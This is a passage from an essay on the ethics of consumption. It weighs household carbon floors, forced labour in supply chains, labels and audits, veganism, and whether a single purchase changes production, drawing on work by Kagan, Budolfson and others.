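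Much of this comes from how the class counted government spending. Police, roads, libraries, courts and the military serve everyone, so the students divided their cost equally among all residents, which came to $4,391 each in 1997. Each person's footprint therefore included a share of the emissions from these services, such as those from the military's fuel, however little that person bought. The students assigned schooling and public health insurance only to the people who used them.

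Part of the 8.5 tonnes was avoidable, although it is often called a floor and Gutowski used that word too. It includes the homeless person's food and the shelter's heating, and different food would have changed the total. It is also only the lowest footprint among the 18 ways of life studied, and another way of life might have had a lower one.

The share of government emissions is closer to a true floor, although its size depends on how the emissions are divided. If the class had divided the army's emissions in proportion to taxes paid, it would have assigned hardly any to the homeless person and a great deal to the banker, but the army would have emitted just as much. Neither person can reduce these emissions by changing what they buy. Moving abroad wouldn't reduce them either, since the patrol cars would drive the same rounds and everyone who stayed would be assigned a slightly larger share.

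The class also asked how far people with about $30,000 a year to spend could cut their energy use. Changes that the researchers considered large but tolerable saved about 30 percent, while halving it would have taken changes they thought most people would not accept. These figures are close to the 25 percent that the European households volunteered to cut and the 50 percent they had to be pushed towards. But the European households judged for themselves what they would accept, whereas the American figures depend on the researchers' view of what is tolerable, which Gutowski admits is debatable.

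Newer accounts isolate the public share better. *Émissions de gaz à effet de serre et empreinte carbone* (2025), from the French environment ministry's statistics office (SDES), puts France's 2024 footprint at 8.2 tonnes per person and attributes about 13 percent of it to services, most of them public. For Sweden, the online data tool Consumption Compass separates household purchases from public consumption and from investment in things like buildings and machinery.

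| Estimate | Tonnes per person | Average footprint | Share of average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, homeless person | 8.5 | 20 | 43% | MIT News |
| France 2024, mainly public services | 1.1 | 8.2 | 13% | SDES |
| Sweden 2022, public consumption | 0.85 | 9.0 | 9% | Consumption Compass |
| Sweden 2022, public consumption and investment | 3.4 | 9.0 | 38% | Consumption Compass |

The invented household's floor is 680 of 1,700 units, or 40 percent, which is near the top of this range. Whether that is realistic for Sweden depends on how much of the 2.6 tonnes from investment responds to purchases. A new school will be built whatever the shopper buys, but retailers eventually build fewer warehouses if people order fewer parcels. The Swedish floor should therefore include all of the emissions from public consumption, part of those from investment, and those from keeping a person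 fed and warm. Nobody seems to have calculated this total.

Carbon calculators assign some emissions equally to every user only because data on individual differences are missing. Nos Gestes Climat's *Societal services* explains that its calculator for the French public gives everyone the same share of emissions from hospitals and courts, on the ground that only democratic decisions can change those. But the calculator also divides emissions from telephone networks, insurance and the post equally, even between someone who has never owned a phone and someone with three, because its makers don't yet have the data to divide them any other way.

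### What happens when the electricity gets cleaner

The emissions that households cannot avoid fall when power stations stop burning coal and gas, because hospitals, courts and street lamps use the same grid as homes. In France, emissions from electricity fell by 24.4 percent in 2024, according to SDES, as nuclear, hydroelectric and other renewable plants produced more. This slightly reduced the emissions from treating patients in French hospitals, without any action by the patients.

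It is harder to tell how fast the floor is falling. The average French footprint fell from 9.5 tonnes in 2019 to 8.2 in 2024, and Statistics Sweden's *Environmental accounts* (2025) records a 9 percent drop in Swedish emissions from private consumption, public consumption and investment in 2023. Neither figure separates the floor from other emissions. The gap between the American 8.5 tonnes and the French 1.1 doesn't show the rate either, since the two figures count different things. A cleaner grid at home can cut only some of the emissions, because half of the French footprint comes from imports and snowploughs still run on diesel. The French Ministry of Ecology (2025) mentions an often-cited ceiling for 2050 of about 2 tonnes per person, including public services. At today's level, those services alone would use up more than half of it.

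Cleaner electricity also changes which personal efforts are worth making. Cap, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon footprint reduction potential of consumption changes in five European countries*, estimated the effect of 47 changes in Germany, Spain, Hungary, Latvia and Sweden in 2015, and again in 2030 and 2050 on the assumption that industry cuts its emissions quickly. In Germany, switching to renewable electricity would have saved 0.7 tonnes per person in 2015 but would save less than 0.05 tonnes in 2050, because the ordinary grid supply would already be clean. In Sweden, where the grid was already nearly free of fossil fuels in 2015, the switch saves practically nothing in any of the three years. The saving from a heat pump in Germany, by contrast, rises from 0.1 tonnes to 1.0, because the pump replaces gas with electricity that has become clean.

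Cleaner grids hardly reduce the emissions of cars that burn petrol. Replacing cars with walking and cycling saves an average of between 1.0 and 1.4 tonnes per person across the five countries in all three years. This average includes people without cars, so a driver may save considerably more. For people who fly, giving up flying saves between 2.5 and 4.4 times the average for the whole population. As grids improve, the emissions the shopper cannot avoid should fall, and her car will make up a larger share of those she still can.

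Instead of giving up her car, she might switch to an electric one. Cap and colleagues find that this saves 0.9 to 1.2 tonnes, most of what giving up the car would save. This option could reverse the verdict on giving up the car. Suppose an electric car averted 340 of the 400 units in the household's table for a burden of 30. Going without a car would then avert only 60 more units and add 70 units of burden, so even a maximizing consequentialist would let the household keep driving. But people in the HOPE study often considered electric cars impractical because of their price and the lack of charging stations. The table omits this option, so it describes a household that can't afford an electric car or has nowhere to charge one.

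## Labour abuses and animal deaths in supply chains, and the cost of finding out

Forced labour is much harder to trace than carbon emissions. A litre of petrol releases about the same amount of carbon whoever burns it, but a chocolate bar made with forced labour looks and tastes like any other, so a shopper who wants to avoid such bars must first find out which ones they are.

Research cost is Lichtenberg's term for the time and effort it takes to learn whether a purchase does harm and what to buy instead. Lichtenberg separates this from the cost of "mindfulness", the attention a person needs to break a convenient habit. Giving up beef took the shopper almost no research, but for a few days she had to stop herself reaching for the mince. Switching to a different chocolate bar would be easy once she had found out which one to buy. Research cost also makes up most of the 80 units of burden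 the household would take on by tracing every ingredient and supplier.

A law can reduce the research and self-control consumers need to avoid harm. Once a city bans plastic bags, as San Francisco did in 2007, shoppers no longer have to study the case against them or resist taking one, though they may need a while to remember to bring their own.

### Where a buyer's knowledge runs out

A manufacturer's first-tier suppliers sell to it directly, its second-tier suppliers sell to those firms, and so on. If every firm bought from ten others, a manufacturer would have ten suppliers in the first tier, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. Real suppliers overlap, so the true numbers are smaller, but the work of checking still multiplies with each tier. Clearing a product means checking every supplier, because a single bad one is enough to rule it out.

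A chocolate manufacturer knows which refinery it buys sugar from, and the refinery knows where it gets its raw sugar, but the wrapper tells a shopper in the United States only that the bar contains sugar. Some of the raw sugar comes from the Dominican Republic, which sends nearly all its raw sugar exports to the United States. The U.S. Department of Labor's *List of Goods Produced by Child Labor or Forced Labor* has included Dominican sugarcane since 2009. It describes forced labour, particularly among workers of Haitian origin, on land belonging to private companies, the state and small independent growers. The department thinks candy may contain this sugar, but it can't say which candy. If a mill crushes cane from several growers together, even its owner can't tell whose cane went into a given sack.

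Mixing can start even earlier. Thai dealers often combine fish from boats that use forced labour with imported fish, which may also come from such boats. Processors turn some of this into feed for shrimp and poultry, so someone who buys the shrimp is several steps removed from any forced labour used to catch the fish in its feed.

Even people close to the abuse can miss it. *USTR “Section 301” Forced Labor Determinations Irreparably Flawed* (Gresser, 2026) describes a labour contractor that supplied Central American workers to onion and blueberry farmers in Georgia from 2015 to 2020. The contractor's officers took the workers' passports, kept part of their wages and threatened them with violence, and almost none of the farmers knew. If farmers can't tell how their own pickers are treated, a shopper four firms away has little chance of finding out. According to the International Labour Organization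 (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, the forced labour behind rich countries' imports is probably most common in the production of raw materials, the stage furthest from the shopper.

### How much trade is at risk

*Importing risk*, part of the human rights group Walk Free's index of modern slavery, estimates that the G20 countries import more than $468 billion worth of products at risk of forced labour. The United States accounts for nearly $170 billion of this, and the main products are electronics, clothing, palm oil, solar panels and textiles (Connecticut Public, 2023). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australia growing calls for stronger anti slavery act reforms* (2026) estimates that Australia imported nearly AU$100 billion worth of goods at heightened risk in 2024, about one dollar in every five it spent on imports.

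"At risk" is a much broader category than "made with forced labour". Walk Free identifies suspect products and adds up the value of all imports of them, so a shirt made without forced labour counts in full if it belongs to a suspect category. But Walk Free counts only the five most valuable at-risk products for each country, which leaves out other at-risk imports.

Gresser (2026) gives much lower figures in *U.S. Customs blocks about $0.8 billion worth of goods a year*, where he argues against new American tariffs that the government justified by pointing to forced labour. The $0.8 billion in his title is about 0.03 percent of American goods imports. The ILO estimates that forced labour in industry and farming earns $40 billion a year in illegal profits, and Gresser calculates that even if all of this came from exports, only about 0.2 percent of the world's exports would contain forced labour.

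The true amount could be higher than either figure. Customs officers can block only goods they suspect, and Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that the American government found firms evading the ban by processing suspect Chinese inputs in third countries. The 0.2 percent figure uses profits in place of sales. If employers made ten cents of profit on each dollar of goods produced with forced labour, $40 billion in profits would mean $400 billion in sales, though many of those goods would never be exported. Nobody has measured the trade directly, and for the United States alone the high and low figures differ by a factor of about 200.

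None of this helps shoppers much. The U.S. Department of Labor lists 204 goods from 82 countries, including coffee, rice, cotton, fish, footwear and gold, some of them for child labour rather than forced labour. The department's *ImportWatch*, which matches the list to trade data, states that a listing doesn't show that any particular import involved abuse. A shopper can learn from *ImportWatch* that shirts carry a risk of abuse, but not which of two shirts to buy.

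A purchase that avoids one harm can contribute to another. WRI recommends solar panels as one way to cut emissions, but the U.S. Department of Labor reports that many of the largest makers of solar parts buy polysilicon, their basic material, directly from firms that the department believes use forced labour.

### What labels and audits deliver

Certification labels are meant to spare buyers the work of researching how a product was made. Oya, Schaefer and Skalidou (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Agricultural Certification in Developing Countries*, reviewed 43 quantitative studies comparing certified producers with uncertified ones. Certified farmers got prices about 14 percent higher and earned about 11 percent more from the crop. But hired workers' wages were about 13 percent lower under certified employers, and the review found no clear gain in farmers' total household income. Few of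 these studies assigned certification at random, so the wage gap may partly reflect which farms sign up. Still, there is little evidence that paying extra for certified coffee raises pickers' wages.

De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015) explain in *Fair Trade and Free Entry* how the farmers' gain can disappear too. Fairtrade buyers pay a guaranteed premium, so more cooperatives pay for certification. They then produce more certified coffee than these buyers want and have to sell the rest at the ordinary price. In records from an association of Central American coffee cooperatives, producers' expected benefit after certification costs was close to zero.

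A simpler weakness of audits is that the factory often pays the auditor. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid them, and when they had inspected the same factory before. The researchers couldn't see what the auditors had missed, so part of the difference might be that those factories had fewer violations.

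An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat largely rules out that explanation, although it concerned pollution rather than labour. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly chose half of 473 industrial plants, assigned auditors to them, paid the auditors from a central fund and double-checked their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited then polluted less. So audits can work, but shoppers can't see from a label who paid the auditor.

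Governments could take over the research, as San Francisco did with bags. The United States already bans imports made with forced labour, but *The Section 301 Forced Labor Import Ban Report* (2026), a critique of the government's case for the tariffs, argues that it enforces the ban poorly. Customs had 55 orders in force against suspect goods, very few for a problem the government describes as pervasive. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Compliance Tools Announced as Section 301 Probes Continue* lists the official tools for tracing supplies across several tiers, but these are meant for companies rather than consumers.

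### Main dishes and trace ingredients

Animal products take much less research to recognise than products made with abusive labour, because anyone can see that a roast chicken came from an animal. The biggest changes a person can make for animals are therefore the easiest to identify, and the remaining obstacles are mostly habit and taste.

The number of animals killed depends on which animal people eat, because a steer yields more than 200 kilograms of meat and a chicken about two. A household that replaced 25 kilograms of beef a year with chicken would cut its emissions but kill more animals, since it would eat about a dozen birds instead of roughly a tenth of a steer. The shopper avoided this trade-off by switching to lentils.

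Avoiding trace ingredients, by contrast, takes a lot of reading and prevents very little harm. Suppose the consumer eats a packet of crisps every week that contains a gram of milk powder. That comes to about 50 grams a year, made from less than half a litre of milk, which a modern dairy cow produces in about half an hour. A daily glass of milk adds up to 73 litres a year, more than three days of the cow's output. She can give up the glass with one decision, but to avoid the powder she has to read the back of every packet. Refusing packets marked "may contain traces of milk" does nothing for cows, because the label only warns people with allergies about shared machinery.

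### "As far as is possible and practicable"

The Vegan Society, a British charity, defines veganism as a way of living that seeks to exclude exploitation of animals and cruelty to them "as far as is possible and practicable". Most people who argue about veganism end up arguing about this clause.

The word "practicable" makes the definition of veganism depend on a person's circumstances. Without it, the definition would be extremely strict, since it is possible to refuse a medicine because its capsule contains gelatine. Requiring equal effort from a healthy city-dweller and someone who is allergic to soya and nuts and lives near one small shop would lead to quite different diets, while requiring them to avoid the same amount of harm would make the second person work far harder. The clause seems to favour equal effort, but it doesn't specify how much.

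In practice, many vegans follow a simpler rule and buy nothing that contains animal ingredients or that a company has tested on animals. This rule forbids a spoonful of honey a month but permits a car, even though building roads destroys habitat and may well do more harm. A vegan could defend this distinction by citing the definition, because roads don't exploit animals and nobody builds them out of cruelty. But someone who became vegan because animals suffer has no obvious reason to care whether the suffering counts as exploitation.

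A better defence of the simple rule is that it requires little research. A vegan can apply it in seconds, other people can see whether she keeps it, and a movement probably gains from a standard that everyone understands. But the rule also misdirects effort. A person who eats meat twice a year fails it, and committed vegans spend time checking labels for milk powder when they might do more by persuading a neighbour to eat less chicken.

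### Animals killed in growing crops

Growing plants also kills animals, because ploughs and harvesters crush mice and farmers poison others to protect the grain. Davis (2003), an animal scientist, argued in *The Least Harm Principle May Require that Humans Consume a Diet Containing Large Herbivores* that a vegan diet might therefore kill more animals than one with some grass-fed beef. He estimated 15 deaths a year on each hectare of cropland and 7.5 on each hectare of pasture. At those rates, 1.8 billion field animals would die each year if all 120 million hectares of American cropland grew plants for people to eat. Using half of that land for grazing would reduce the total to 1.35 billion.

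Matheny (2003) replied in *Least Harm* that Davis had compared equal areas of land when he should have compared equal amounts of food. Grass-fed beef needs about ten hectares to produce the protein that soya and maize produce on one. Davis's figures then imply 75 animal deaths for the beef, not counting the cattle, and 15 for the plants.

The figure of 15 is doubtful. It draws on a British study that radio-collared 33 wood mice before a harvest. About half soon died, one killed by the harvester and the others eaten by predators, mostly because the harvest had removed the mice's cover. In *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture*, Fischer and Lamey (2018) combine earlier estimates to get about 7.3 billion deaths a year in the United States, four times Davis's figure, but argue that this is much too high. Part of the disagreement is philosophical, over whether the farmer is responsible when an owl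 catches a mouse in the stubble. These totals also leave out insects, which could outweigh everything else in the calculation if they can suffer.

Crop deaths are still no reason to go back to chicken or pork. Farmed chickens and pigs eat crops, and considerably more food than their meat provides, so producing that meat kills animals in the fields as well as the chickens and pigs themselves. The estimates are too poor to settle whether a little beef from cattle that ate only grass would kill fewer animals than the same protein from beans, though Davis may be right that it would for some pastures and some fields. Many of these deaths are part of the harm a household cannot avoid, because it has to eat something.

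### Whether consumers must find out

Many philosophers think consumers have a duty to inquire. *Consumer Responsibility and Obscurity* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2017) calls this the "standard view", on which people should learn the history of at least some of the products they buy and then choose the cleaner ones. Waheed Hussain, who defends this view, holds that consumers as a group must monitor the global economy and shop accordingly.

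Barry (2015), in *Modern slavery and the responsibilities of individual consumers*, argues that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. Few people believe that ordinary Americans before the Civil War were free to ignore slavery just because each of them could do little about it. He grants that shoppers often can't tell whether an alternative is better, but thinks they should keep trying and accept some extra cost when a better product seems to be available. When none is, he thinks they should look for other ways to address the abuse, such as joining a campaign.

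The essay in Ethics & International Affairs argues, against the standard view, that knowing a product is linked to harm isn't enough, because the buyer also has to know that the alternative isn't worse. The trade in minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo helped to fund militias, but when electronics companies began avoiding those minerals, violence rose in many areas because militias that had been taxing miners turned to looting farming villages. Some companies stopped buying from the whole region, which hurt poor miners who had nothing to do with the war. Mistakes do further harm if people who believe they have bought something ethical then give less to charity, and the essay cites some evidence that they do. It also raises the concern that blaming shoppers draws blame away from managers, investors and governments.

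The Congo case is a serious objection to choosing products based on headlines. It doesn't refute the duty to inquire, since a buyer who had inquired further might have learned about the looted villages. But it makes that duty much harder to fulfil, because she would have to find out both where the minerals came from and what the miners and militias did after the buyers left. The objection is much weaker against giving up meat. Miners can lose their income when customers go elsewhere, but a chicken that is never bred because demand fell isn't made worse off.

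### When not knowing excuses

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who treats a premature baby with too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know the danger, but would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Whether his ignorance excuses him seems to depend on his earlier choice not to read it. Likewise, whether the shopper can plead ignorance about her chocolate depends on whether she ought to have looked into it.

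That depends partly on what looking would achieve. Suppose an evening's reading imposes 2 units of burden and gives her a one-in-ten chance of finding a brand that averts 5 units of harm a year at no further burden, assuming her purchases affect production at all. The reading would then avert an expected half a unit of harm a year. It outweighs its burden only if what she learns stays true for more than four years, and suppliers often change sooner. A maximizing consequentialist would tell her to spend the evening on something else, and she could then eat the chocolate without blame.

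The doctor does not have this excuse, because reading the journal is his job, the baby's sight is at stake, and what he learns will help every premature baby he treats. A supermarket's buyer is closer to the doctor than to the shopper, because an afternoon of her research can change what thousands of people eat.

The shopper's excuse for not researching brands also no longer holds once a friend tells her about a better one. Nor does it cover someone who avoids reading an article about chocolate because she suspects she won't like what it says. If she thinks the article is likely to be right, her chance of learning something useful is much higher than one in ten, so she has more reason to read it than someone who suspects nothing.

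## Whether one purchase makes a difference

The shopper's evening of reading about chocolate could do some good only if switching brands changed what somebody grows or makes, and it may not. The managers of a supermarket that sells a thousand chickens a week won't notice whether she buys one, and the farmer is even less likely to. The inefficacy problem is the worry that one person's purchase makes no difference to the harm done. If the worry is justified, B(e), the harm the household averts with e units of burden, stays at zero however much burden it takes on, rather than rising with diminishing returns. A maximizing consequentialist would then tell the household to go on eating beef and keep the car.

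Kagan points out in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that people want to condemn buying factory-farmed chicken because of what happens when millions do it. Yet if we judge each act by its own outcome, we seem to have no reason to condemn any single purchase. Consequentialists can't answer this objection by replying that only outcomes matter, as they can with most others, because it is about outcomes rather than something else, such as rights.

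### A shop that reorders after every 25 chickens

Kagan thinks each purchase might well make a difference, and that this is enough. His argument goes like this:

1. A butcher doesn't respond to every sale, but he has to respond to sales somehow, or he would run out of chickens or end up throwing them away.
2. Suppose he orders a new crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. Then 24 purchases out of 25 change nothing, and the other one leads a farm to raise and kill 25 more birds.
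3. The customer can't see how many he has sold, so for all she knows she has a 1 in 25 chance of setting off the order.
4. The expected effect of her purchase (the size of each possible effect multiplied by its probability) is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken.
5. A factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the customer would lose by eating something else.
6. When people can't know what an act will lead to, they should go by its expected effect, so she shouldn't buy the chicken.

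Kagan takes the fifth step for granted. The figure of 25 doesn't matter, because if the butcher ordered 144 at a time, she would have a 1 in 144 chance of causing an order of 144, and the expected effect of her purchase would be the same.

He also corrects a slip in the second step. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If 67 people buy a chicken today, the fiftieth triggers the second order, but the next customer would have triggered it if she had stayed at home, so no single purchase makes a difference. If exactly 50 people buy one, any of them could have prevented the second order by staying away. Without further information, the chance that the total is a multiple of 25 is still 1 in 25.

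A customer who somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken today could buy the sixty-seventh without harming any bird. Kagan accepts this, leaving aside any influence she has on other people, but thinks shoppers hardly ever know such things.

### T-shirts that nobody wears

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that we often know enough to reject the third step. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the rest to burn in his stove. If Richard sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month.

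So there is a threshold, and crossing it would add 5,000 shirts. A customer crosses it only if exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt this month. Anyone who knows Richard's sales figures knows that the chance of this is far smaller than the roughly 1 in 5,000 that Kagan's reasoning implies. The expected effect of buying a shirt is therefore close to zero, even though Richard prints more than one shirt for every shirt he sells.

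Budolfson thinks meat is similar. At each stage between farm and shop, some meat passes its date and goes into dog food or animal feed, and this slack can absorb a small change in sales before the change reaches the farm. The slack needn't be large as long as it is always there. He compares the shopper to a voter in an election where one candidate is known to be well ahead. The number of cattle also depends on other things. Ranchers with their own land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to breed and feed, and those who lease grazing from the government tend to fill every permit. Even if one shopper moved the price of cattle by a cent, the number of cattle would barely change.

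### How much production falls

McMullen and Halteman (2018) reply in *Against Inefficacy Objections* that slack in the supply chain doesn't tell a shopper how close she is to a threshold. Richard's customer has his sales figures and the voter has polls, but the shopper has no idea what her supermarket is about to order. Unsold chicken on the shelf might even mean that the shop has been ordering too much and is about to cut back. McMullen, an economist, and Halteman, a philosopher, agree that most farmers carry on when prices dip. But farmers who were barely making a living lose a contract, wait longer for the next delivery of chicks, or sell their land, and the market as a whole adjusts within about six months to a year.

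A store can also waste a lot of food and still adjust its orders to demand. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, imagine one grocer who orders as many chickens as he expects to sell, and another who always orders a thousand more than he expects to sell. The second wastes far more, but when expected sales fall by one, both cut their orders by one.

Isaacs and colleagues base their main argument on what happens when many people change what they buy. They cite an estimate by the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, which implies that if people bought a million fewer chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 fewer. The drop in production is smaller because weaker demand lowers the price, and other people then eat more chicken. In the simplest market model, production falls by S / (S + D) chickens for each chicken not bought. When the price rises by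 1 percent, S is the percentage by which production rises and D is the percentage by which purchases fall.

In the online discussion *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative elasticity of chicken?* (Rose 2019), a commenter cites a review of American studies that puts the elasticity of demand for poultry, D, at about 0.68. If the elasticity of supply, S, were 2, each chicken not bought would reduce production by 2/2.68, or about 0.75 chickens. If S were zero, production would not fall, and abstaining would only make chicken cheaper for other buyers.

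The true figure could be higher, because S grows as farms have time to open or close. A forum post called *How much does consumption affect production?* argues that in the long run production falls roughly one for one with consumption. The figure could also be lower. Rose found an older range of 0.06 to 0.7, in a report that its publisher no longer considered up to standard. *Examining the Economic Basis of Ethical Vegetarianism* (2025) uses American data on pork and chicken, and finds that production moves in the same direction as spending but by a smaller proportion. Production responds more when spending falls than when it rises.

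All these estimates concern large groups, so Budolfson could accept them and still deny that one shopper matters. Isaacs and colleagues have two arguments against that position. One is that the effect of a million purchases is the sum of the effects of each purchase. If the total is 760,000, the average is 0.76, so the shopper's purchase could have almost no expected effect only if some of the others had far more. It is hard to see why they would. A million extra chickens a week, spread across the United States, is fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket already sells the meat of more than a thousand.

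Their other argument allows production to change in big, irregular jumps. Suppose a shopper is 95 percent sure that Americans will eat between 9.58 and 9.62 billion chickens this year. She doesn't know where in that range the total will fall, so she can't rule out that her purchase will trigger a jump, and her expected effect is an average over all the possible totals. To calculate it, they subtract a margin from the large-scale figure of 0.76. The margin is the chance of the total falling within a given stretch of one million, at most 4 percent, multiplied by 2, because they assume that a million purchases lead to no more than two million chickens. That leaves at least 0.68 chickens per purchase. They warn against taking the number literally, but it is well above zero. The argument doesn't apply to Richard's customer, because he knows the month's sales to within a couple of thousand and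 the threshold is well outside that range.

Long supply chains don't support the objection either. If nine in ten signals of demand were lost between the shop and the farm, the expected effect of one purchase would fall to a tenth, but so would the effect of a million purchases, and farms do respond to millions of purchases.

*Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* (2023) finds that attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference are unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. Budolfson is right that arithmetic alone can't guarantee Kagan's figure of one chicken, but his argument works only for a buyer who knows a good deal about sales and thresholds, and few shoppers do. For an ordinary shopper, three quarters of a chicken is a much better estimate than zero.

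Even when a supply chain has a lot of slack, one purchase may have a noticeable effect in expectation. The philosopher Andrew Chignell imagines a restaurant chain that orders a million chickens a month as long as its monthly sales stay between 19.9 million and 20 million sandwiches, as they have for ten years. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying one chicken's worth of sandwiches there adds more than 0.08 chickens to the expected order. By that estimate, the purchase is wrong if a chicken's suffering is more than about 12 times as bad as going without the sandwiches.

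If slack did absorb everything, that might not count against consequentialism. In *When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020), Chappell argues that the strongest reasons for thinking one person shouldn't bother are equally reasons for thinking the whole group shouldn't. If all the people who might give up chicken were too few to reduce demand by more than the slack could absorb, they would be giving it up for nothing, and a theory that implied they shouldn't bother would be right.

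### Why emissions are different

When a shopper burns a litre of petrol, the carbon dioxide goes straight into the air, regardless of how any butcher or wholesaler responds. Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so each tonne makes the world very slightly hotter. The damage may still come in steps, for example when a flood rises high enough to get over a sea wall. But there are a great many such steps, spread across the world and many centuries, and nobody can know that her own tonne won't trigger one, so each tonne adds some expected harm.

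Gesang's *Utilitarianism and Heuristics* describes a simple method for estimating one person's share of the harm from climate change: divide the person's emissions by all the emissions responsible for climate change, then multiply by the total harm that climate change will do. The philosopher John Nolt published a calculation of this kind in 2011. He put the average American's lifetime emissions at about one two-billionth of the world's current and near-term total. He supposed that this total would kill or seriously harm four billion people over the next thousand years, which would make the average American responsible for the death or serious harm of about two people. If a tenth of the average American's emissions came from driving, a lifetime of driving would account for about a fifth of one death or serious harm.

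The figure of four billion is little better than a guess. If the true number were 400 million, the driver's share would be a fiftieth of a person. Gesang also points out that the method is not an expected-utility analysis, because it ignores how probable the various effects are. It gives an average, which is probably a reasonable guide for emissions, though it may be too low for a tonne emitted now, because damage tends to grow faster than temperature.

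The remaining uncertainty is whether petrol the shopper doesn't buy stays unburned. If she buys less, the price falls a little and somebody else may drive more, just as her neighbours may buy more chicken when it gets cheaper. Budolfson himself notes in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* that the supply of petrol has much less slack than the supply of meat, so slack is less of a problem here.

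He is more doubtful about electricity. He argues that switching off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much power stations generate, because the change is too small to matter in a large grid. This is a weak example, because grid operators have to match generation to demand from moment to moment. When thousands of households each make a small change, generation has to change too, so each household's expected effect should be close to its share of the total change.

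### Helping without making a difference

Some harms may have no thresholds. Kagan describes a torture victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. One switch adds too little current for the victim to feel, but all thousand together put him in agony. No one who flips a switch seems to have even a small chance of hurting him.

Kagan replies that this case is impossible. The victim says he isn't in pain when no switches are on and says he is when all of them are on, so somewhere in between, one more switch must change his answer. That switch is a trigger like the twenty-fifth chicken, so each person risks making the pain worse.

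The philosopher Julia Nefsky has criticized this way of finding a difference in every case, and thinks we don't need to find one. In *How you can help, without making a difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help bring about a good outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. The act only has to be non-superfluous, which means there must be a real possibility that the outcome won't come about partly because too few people act this way.

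One of her cases comes from Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men lie thirsty in the desert, and ten thousand other people can each pour a pint of water into a cart to be shared among the men. One pint shared among so many is too little for anyone to notice. But a woman who adds her pint while the cart might still run short is helping to relieve their thirst, which she wouldn't be if the cart were already sure to hold enough. By the same test, a shopper helps when she gives up beef, since cattle farming may well go on doing harm partly because too few people give it up.

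This explains why it seems wrong to call the pint pointless, but it is less useful for deciding how much the shopper must give up. On Kagan's argument she can weigh one chicken against her burden, whereas Nefsky's gives her a reason of no definite size. That reason might be enough for the lentils, but if the climate would be the same either way, it is hard to see why helping should require her to visit her father less often. A consequentialist can't use Nefsky's account unless something in the outcome changes. Schwarz (2025), in *The Inefficacy Objection and New Ethical Veganism*, suggests that replies to the inefficacy problem may better support the more modest claim that being vegan is morally good but not necessarily a duty. Other philosophers leave outcomes aside and blame the buyer for being complicit.

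### Quinoa, and purchases that help and harm at once

People disagree about whether buying one chicken has any effect, but they agree on which direction the effect would take. For some products even the direction is unclear. *Market Harms and Market Benefits* (Wilkinson 2022) gives the example of quinoa, a grain that hardly anyone outside Peru and Bolivia ate until the early 2000s. Between 2005 and 2015, exports from the two countries grew more than tenfold, and the price rose from $350 a tonne to a peak of $2,770. Quinoa came to cost more than chicken in Peruvian markets. Local people ate much less of it, and some commentators predicted widespread malnutrition.

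But quinoa farmers are among the poorest people in both countries, and the average Peruvian who eats quinoa earns about three times as much as a farmer who grows it. The farmers' incomes rose sharply, and economists later found that even local consumers, as a group, ended up wealthier because so much money had come into their communities.

Wilkinson calculates that each extra $10 a shopper spends on quinoa costs other consumers at least $13.90 in expectation and gives producers the same amount. The transfer can be larger than the purchase because a slightly higher price applies to every bag anyone buys. Quinoa purchases move money from richer people to poorer ones, but $10 spent on wheat moves between $5 and $67 in the opposite direction. By Wilkinson's figures, spending $10 on wheat rather than quinoa therefore shifts about $19 to $81 from poor to rich.

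Wilkinson includes lentils among the things people ought not to buy, at least when they like a less harmful alternative just as much. The shopper who gave up beef for lentils may have made a staple food slightly more expensive for people much poorer than she is. This is no reason to go back to beef, since many cattle eat grain and buying their meat also raises crop prices. But it might be a reason to eat something else some evenings.

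These figures, like the chicken argument, assume that a single purchase moves the market by roughly its average share. Many philosophers also deny that harm done through prices gives anyone a moral reason to avoid causing it. Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the example of an inventor who finds a way to make lace by machine and so lowers the value of a rival's stock, which doesn't seem to violate the rival's rights. Wilkinson answers that little is at stake in that case, the gains plausibly balance the losses, and the rival would gladly have done the same to the inventor. These conditions may not hold when a poor family can't afford bread.

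Whether to buy quinoa also depends on the kind of duty involved. If only outcomes count, a buyer can purchase it gladly, because a dollar does more for a poor farmer than for a better-off customer. The purchase is harder to justify if the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help, because benefits to farmers don't obviously excuse making another family's dinner more expensive.

### How sure the household can be

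The household's table assumed that each option averts its full average share of the harm linked to it. If one household's choices are expected to avert less than that, some options may no longer be worth their burden. For a maximizer, an option is still worth taking only if the fraction of the average effect it can be expected to have is at least its burden divided by the harm averted in the table.

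| Option | Burden | Harm averted at the average effect | Fraction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop eating beef | 10 | 300 | 3% |
| B: drop one long flight | 20 | 250 | 8% |
| C: keep phones longer | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| D: give up a suburban car | 100 | 400 | 25% |
| E: trace every ingredient and supplier | 80 | 20 | 400% |

The household can be most confident about beef. If beef production responds as chicken production does, giving up beef averts about 228 units instead of 300. Even with a response of 0.08, as for Chignell's restaurant chain, it would avert 24 units, more than twice the burden. The effect may take longer, because cattle take longer to raise than chickens.

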